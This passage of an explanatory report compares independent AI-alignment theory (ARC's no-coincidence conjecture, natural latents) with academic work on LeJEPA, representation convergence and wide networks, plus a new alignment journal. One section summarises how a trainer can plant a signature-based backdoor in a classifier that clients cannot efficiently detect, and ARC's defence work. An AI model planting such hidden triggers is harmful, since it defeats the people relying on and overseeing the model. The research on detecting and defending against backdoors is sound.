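The organisers published nine workshop papers on 28 April 2025, about eight months after the conference. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel called the delay "silly" and thought two months should be the maximum. They had randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two others to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They had been most unsure whether enough people would submit papers, but enough did, and they thought the overall quality was good.

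Wentworth and Lorell later called this paper "mediocre", because the stochastic version had forced them to attach the same confusing caveat to everything in it. In the March 2025 abstract, they ask when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of another's. In the rewritten abstract, they ask when one agent's latents are a *function* of the other's, which has an exact meaning. They also added a worked example with code, and connected the problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that different theories can make all the same predictions.

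Wentworth and Lorell posted the new version on LessWrong and on arXiv, a free server where researchers deposit papers with or without peer review. Review for the proceedings had not removed the main fault. They rewrote the paper because they believed they had proved that the cleaner version lost no generality. Harwood and Gillen then found a flaw in that proof, and Wentworth and Lorell had to add a correction to the introduction, though the paper's theorems still held. For ten months, until Lorell's proof of August 2026, they could not fully justify the choice behind the more readable version.

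For the second conference, ODYSSEY, the organisers paid reviewers and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a public "reviewer abstract". This describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, its relation to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. *An Alignment Journal*, the April 2026 plan for the new journal, puts the cost at about $850 per paper. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the wording, although the organisers had expected it.

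### A permanent journal

The journal's planners want to pay reviewers more than ODYSSEY did. Under one possible scale, a reviewer would receive $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work, with bonuses for finishing early and writing the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and chosen for the abstract, would earn $1,500. The planners compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical American research paper.

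By autumn 2026 *The Alignment Journal* was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open to everyone in October. Its senior editors include Kosoy and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, alongside professors from MIT, Stanford and University College London, and Christiano is an adviser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports Wentworth and Lorell, provided some of the money. The journal therefore brings in academic judgement but is not independent of the people it was set up to review. An adviser can act as an ombudsman for complaints against the editors.

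Its rules would change what theorists write. With few exceptions, every submission must already be on arXiv or a similar server, a step that forum authors are often urged to take but not required to. The editors welcome counterexamples and failed attempts at formalisation, so Harwood and Gillen's refutation would be in scope. They will decline essays about research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Such essays make up much of what independent researchers write for funders and newcomers.

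ARC made its work easier to use without waiting for journal publication. Entrants to its 2022 contest submitted written proposals and waited for ARC's staff to judge them. By 2026, outsiders could submit a program and see its score.

### From Gowers's essay to neural networks

The clearest case of an idea crossing between ARC and academia began with a paper in a philosophy journal, *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023). Gowers argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement probable, they are judging how likely it is that there is a reason for the statement. His abstract calls the link between reasons and truth the "no-miracle" principle, and ARC later turned this principle into its conjecture.

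Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently natural statements, and gives criteria for naturalness. Without this limit, anyone could invent a striking coincidence. For example, someone could look up ten digits of π and then state that those digits occur at that place. The chance of a random match is one in 10 billion, but the match needs no explanation because the person chose the statement after seeing the digits.

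ARC wanted a conjecture that someone could prove or refute. Its researchers formulated the no-coincidence conjecture in 2023 but did not publish it until February 2025, when they had not worked on it directly for a while. ARC's post describes two earlier attempts. The first treated it as a coincidence if a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. This failed because some natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output, so the property is not surprising. A checker could also test a few inputs and ignore the explanation.

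In the second attempt, a circuit turned 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. A few tests could no longer show whether a circuit had this property, but the circuits still did not behave like random functions. Reversible circuits appeared to solve both problems.

ARC's version fixes one property in advance, so people cannot choose the coincidence afterwards. But it covers every circuit with that property, however contrived. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

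To attract complexity theorists, ARC compared the conjecture with NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a search problem of a certain broad kind has no solution, there is a short proof of this. ARC's conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if the checker could never wrongly accept a circuit.

The argument for this comparison contains an error that a referee might have caught. ARC starts with an ordinary circuit and builds a reversible one that leaves its last n bits unchanged when the first circuit outputs 1 and flips them when it outputs 0. If some input makes the first circuit output 1, the reversible circuit can turn an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros, so it lacks the property. The post states the reverse, but its conclusion still holds if "satisfiable" is changed to "unsatisfiable".

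Forum readers tested the conjecture in other ways. One pointed out that Toffoli gates, which flip one bit only when two others are both 1, leave an all-zero input unchanged. No circuit made only of these gates could have the property, so the conjecture would be trivially true for such circuits. ARC's circuits avoid this problem because their gates are drawn from all 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. Another reader showed in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) that a plausible extra assumption leads to a stronger version. Hilton told a reader that an amplified version, in which the resources required rise exponentially as the permitted error rate falls, seemed plausible to him. Neyman reported that when ARC generated small circuits using a reader's suggestion, the reason they had the property was obvious at a glance.

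Gowers's essay had also found readers in complexity theory without ARC's help. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024), which appeared four months before ARC's post, uses his account of mathematical practice to argue that what mathematicians do is strange, given what is known about how hard proofs are to find.

Dunbar and Aaronson brought ARC's version closer to AI by replacing the reversible circuits with neural networks that have random weights. In their version, the coincidence is that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative. This is surprising only if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so they worked out when that happens.

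Suppose two inputs produce values with correlation k at one layer. With suitably scaled weights and a very wide network, the correlation at the next layer is

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / (a₀² + a₁² + 2a₂² + 6a₃² + …)

The numbers aₙ describe the activation function, the fixed function each neuron applies. The number a₀ is the function's average output when its input follows the standard bell curve. If a₀ is not zero, even unrelated inputs produce correlated outputs. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.1 rises to 0.37 after one layer and approaches 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU's output makes a₀ zero, and a correlation of 0.1 then falls to about 0.005 after ten layers. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the outputs approach independence exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and a₀ is zero.

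By this test, the ordinary ReLU networks in ARC's own contest are unsuitable for the conjecture. The result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with depth. It also assumes random weights, and it offers a new setting for ARC's conjecture without proving or refuting it there.

ARC's post gave complexity theorists a self-contained statement they could work on without reading the forum's earlier debates. But Aaronson had already worked on the theory of AI safety as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, according to the Alignment Journal. Open Philanthropy, one of ARC's early funders, also paid for the grant that supported the paper.

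## How far did university researchers get on the same questions?

University researchers have worked on several problems that closely match those of ARC and of Wentworth and Lorell, usually with referees and conference deadlines. They are the nearest comparison for studying the effects of publication pressure, but a rough one, because they also had more people and computing power, and some had company jobs. Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who proved two of the theorems below, each belong to both a university and AMI Labs, an AI company.

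### Recovering hidden variables

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent causes from measurements that mix them, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones. If each measurement is a weighted sum of the causes, this works unless more than one cause follows a bell curve. In nonlinear ICA, the mixing can be any function, and the data alone are not enough to identify the causes.

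For example, plotting pairs of values from two independent quantities that each follow the standard bell curve gives a cloud of points that is equally dense in all directions. If every point is then rotated around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the cloud looks the same, and the new coordinates are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. Someone who sees only the cloud can't tell which coordinates are the original ones.

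Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA generally can't identify the hidden variables from the data alone. Researchers have since looked for extra information that makes these variables identifiable, meaning that only one answer fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. They have used changes in signals over time, labels that accompany the data, and interventions. Causal representation learning, a related field, studies hidden variables that may cause one another. Changing one of these variables while holding the others fixed should change a correct description of the data in only one place.

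### When LeJEPA recovers a world's variables

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves a theorem of this kind about a current training method. LeJEPA trains a network on pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video. The network turns each observation into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists in a pair as similar as possible while making the lists as a whole follow a standard bell curve. Without the second requirement, the network could give every observation the same list.

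The theorem assumes that the world has n independent hidden variables z, each following the standard bell curve. Between the two observations they change to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. An unknown process turns the hidden variables into what the network sees. Let h(z) be the list the network produces when the hidden variables are z. If h(z) also follows the standard bell curve, then

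E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)n

and the two sides are equal only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss has therefore recovered the hidden variables, apart from a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each number in the list into parts that depend on z linearly, quadratically, cubically and so on. Between one observation and the next, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A number whose variance is 90% linear and 10% quadratic has a correlation of 0.891, slightly below the best possible 0.9. Any nonlinear distortion, including the twisted cloud, therefore makes the pairs less similar and raises the loss.

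Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by added noise, only those whose variables follow a bell curve have this guarantee. Ordinary ICA, by contrast, fails when the variables follow a bell curve. A computer checked the proofs in Lean, except for some standard results that the researchers assumed.

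In simulations with up to 1,024 hidden variables, weighted sums of the network's numbers accounted for more than 99.9% of the variation in the variables. A harder test used a simulated robot arm with two joints. The joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the network's numbers when the angles followed the random process in the theorem, but no more than 50% when the arm was pursuing goals. Goal-directed movement violates several of the theorem's assumptions, but it is closer to most recordings of people and machines.

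The table sets these assumptions beside those of the theorem that Wentworth and Lorell proved about natural latents.

| | Natural latents | LeJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is compared | Two models, Alice's and Bob's | A trained network and the true hidden variables |
| What the observations must satisfy | Alice and Bob give them the same probabilities and divide them into the same two parts | The pairs come from variables that change by added noise |
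| What the variables must satisfy | Alice's and Bob's latents each make the parts independent, and either part alone determines Alice's | They are independent and follow bell curves |
| Training method | None specified | LeJEPA, at its lowest possible loss |
| Conclusion | Alice's latent is a function of Bob's | The network's list is a rotation or reflection of the true variables |

Neither theorem implies the other. In the world the LeJEPA theorem describes, a pair of observations has no exact natural latent. With ρ at 0.9, either observation leaves 19% of the variance in the other's hidden variables unexplained, so only a constant can be worked out exactly from each one alone. The species of a flower is a natural latent, but the LeJEPA theorem does not cover it because species does not follow a bell curve. Klindt and colleagues had to assume much more about the world, but they reached a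 stronger conclusion, because a rotation is easy to undo while the function from Bob's latent to Alice's may be very hard to compute.

Information theorists had studied both conditions for a natural latent decades earlier. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner studied the redundancy condition by measuring how much information someone can extract with certainty from either of two variables alone. In 1975 Aaron Wyner studied the mediation condition by asking how much information a third variable needs to make two variables independent. Exact natural latents exist when these two quantities are equal. Wentworth and Lorell applied the conditions to a new problem, translating concepts between models.

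### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The closest academic counterpart to the natural abstraction hypothesis is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by four researchers at MIT (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). They proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They expected larger and more capable models to be more alike, because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and because networks tend to find simple solutions.

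To compare a vision model with a language model, they used images with captions. For each captioned image, they found the ten images the vision model placed nearest to the image and the ten captions the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. They also compared 78 vision models with one another, using images alone, and found that the models that did well on more tasks were more alike.

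Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance gives about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference. Their mathematical argument assumes that every observation contains all the information about an event, but they acknowledged that a picture can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech.

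Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later questioned the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They pointed out that some similarity scores rise with a network's width even when two networks have nothing in common, and that searching more layers for the best match also raises the score. They shuffled the captions to see what scores chance would produce, then corrected for it. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA, a measure of overall similarity, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that different models place the same things close together, but that the distances between those things differ from model to model.

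Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, ran the strongest test against the hypothesis. The original comparison used only 1,024 image–caption pairs, so a picture's nearest neighbours might be only vaguely similar to it. When they searched 15 million pairs instead, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a typical case, the vision model's nearest match was a car in the same pose, while the language model's was a caption about the same make of car. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words. Recent language models that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision models.

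Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, while ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007%, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. They found that the correction for chance can by itself remove a trend when researchers first pick the best-matching layers. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when they compared fixed layers. They therefore regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

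*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances. It compares models by the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and offers the result as evidence that relations converge across a whole dataset. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test adds little to the earlier ones.

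Similarity can also arise without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. At least part of the measured agreement therefore comes from the networks' similar designs.

The best evidence in favour comes from translation. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to convert one text model's internal codes into another's without seeing the two models' codes for the same text. In many tests, at least 95% of the converted codes were closer to the correct code than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. This would be impossible if the two sets of codes had unrelated shapes. On medical records, which differed from the training texts, the success rate fell to 1% for one pair of models but stayed at 100% for others. *Platonic Representations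 in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that a rotation could similarly translate codes learned from one person's brain scans into another's without matched examples.

The results of Koepke and colleagues are less of a problem for Wentworth's hypothesis than for the Platonic one. Wentworth's requires different minds to share concepts such as "car", and vision and language models do agree on broad categories. But developers who want an AI to pursue human values may need finer agreement than that, and none of these studies tested whether the shared categories are natural latents.

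### A theorem about convergence

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proved a version of the hypothesis for the family of methods that includes LeJEPA. Suppose one network learns from pairs of photographs and another from pairs of captions, and both sets of pairs connect the same states of the world with the same probabilities. If each network has only one best solution apart from rotation, the two will learn the same representation apart from rotation, even if neither trains on the other's data.

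This result is closer to the story of Alice and Bob than the earlier LeJEPA theorem is, because it compares two learners. It also has a similar weakness, since the networks must receive matching pairs, just as Alice and Bob must divide their observations in the same way. Balestriero and LeCun prove that when the pairs don't match, the networks' disagreement is limited by how much the pairs differ.

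Their experiments suggest that the choice of training pairs matters a great deal. Two captions of one scene share the scene but not the wording, whereas two parts of one document share both, so a network trained on document parts uses some of its capacity on wording. On the original 1,024-pair test, a text model with 109 million weights, trained on captions paired by scene, scored 0.184 for agreement with a vision model, while a language model with 72 billion weights scored 0.154. With the same training texts, the caption model needed 21.6 million samples to match what ordinary next-word training achieved with 900 million. A higher score on the small test does not answer the objection about finer agreement, but it shows that convergence depends on more than size and ability.

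### Undetectable backdoors

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir studied a client who pays someone else to train a classifier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), they proved that the trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a client who can only run it cannot efficiently find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The backdoor checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature. Only the trainer has the secret key, which lets them change the classifier's answer by slightly altering any input. The proof relies on the standard assumption that nobody can forge such signatures.

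They also proved a stronger result for certain simple models built from random features. In these models, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the client can't efficiently detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. This implies that no efficient test can always distinguish a classifier that resists small malicious changes from one that such changes can fool on every input.

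The defender in ARC's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) has an easier task than this client. If the signature check is visible in the network, for example, the defender can run it on the suspicious input and see that the signature is valid. The 2022 paper has no equivalent to ARC's result that defence can be easier than learning.

### The theory of wide networks

ARC's estimates for random networks build on decades of academic work. In the 1990s Radford Neal, then at the University of Toronto, showed that the distribution of a random network's outputs approaches a bell curve as its single hidden layer gets wider. Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin calculated how deeper networks of finite width depart from that limit in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), and found that the departure depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width.

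*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* points out that academic theory usually averages over all possible random weights, while ARC wants the average output of one particular network. In ARC's setup, the final weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so averaging the output over them gives exactly zero for every input, even though a particular network's average output is usually not zero.

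ARC also uses a formula that Oren Wright and colleagues published in 2024. It gives the covariance of two neurons after each passes through an activation function, assuming that their values beforehand follow a joint bell curve. If the function squares its input and the two values have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the new covariance is 2c², so a covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.02. ARC gets the same formula from its own method by ignoring all cumulants beyond the second.

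ARC conjectures that its own method's error also depends on the ratio of depth to width. The relative squared error would be at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks. With 256 neurons per layer, L/n is 1/64 for four layers and 1/8 for 32. If we ignore the constants, tracking one more order would reduce the error bound 64-fold in the shallower network but only eightfold in the deeper one. This is consistent with the trouble contestants had with deep networks.

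### Priority and citations

| Question | Who was first | Who proved more | Who tested more | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering hidden variables | Academics | Academics on what a trained network recovers, Wentworth and Lorell on translation between models | Academics | The background section of *Natural Latents* omits ICA, and the review of earlier work by Klindt and colleagues omits natural latents |
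| Convergence between networks | Academics measured it by 2015, Wentworth stated his hypothesis in 2021, and the Platonic version followed in 2024 | Academics | Academics | Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues, who do not cite Wentworth |
| Hidden backdoors | Academics | Academics on hiding backdoors, ARC on catching triggers | Neither, since both papers are theoretical | ARC cites the 2022 paper |
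| Average output of a wide random network | Academics for averages over weights, apparently ARC for beating sampling on one network | ARC on its own question | ARC | ARC cites the book and Wright's formula |

The independent researchers mainly contributed a new way of asking the first two questions. For the last two, ARC started from existing theory and changed the questions to suit its safety plan.

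### Questions without an academic counterpart

A few questions seem to have had no close academic counterpart when the theorists first asked them. ARC wanted a training method that elicits latent knowledge even from the worst imaginable network. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee that covers every model Bob might have, and Orthogonal tried to define a goal through a hypothetical person's answers. The matching sampling principle is closer to academic work, because complexity theorists have asked for decades whether an algorithm that uses no random numbers can estimate how often a circuit outputs 1. ARC added the explanation and the requirement that the estimate be mechanistic.

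This only modestly supports the claim that universities would not have asked these questions. Nobody has searched the academic literature systematically, and a close match is easy to miss when it uses different vocabulary, as the 1970s work on common information shows. University researchers also took up some of the questions soon after others had stated them. Burns and colleagues ran their experiment on latent knowledge within about a year of ARC's report, and Dunbar and Aaronson extended the no-coincidence conjecture in the same year ARC published it.

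Academic venues also accept speculative work. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" by Huh and colleagues in 2024, despite its low agreement scores between vision and language models, and accepted the correction by Gröger and colleagues two years later. But Huh and colleagues had something they could measure on existing models. ARC had nothing comparable to measure for its worst-case problem in 2021, so a conference paper would have been much harder to write.
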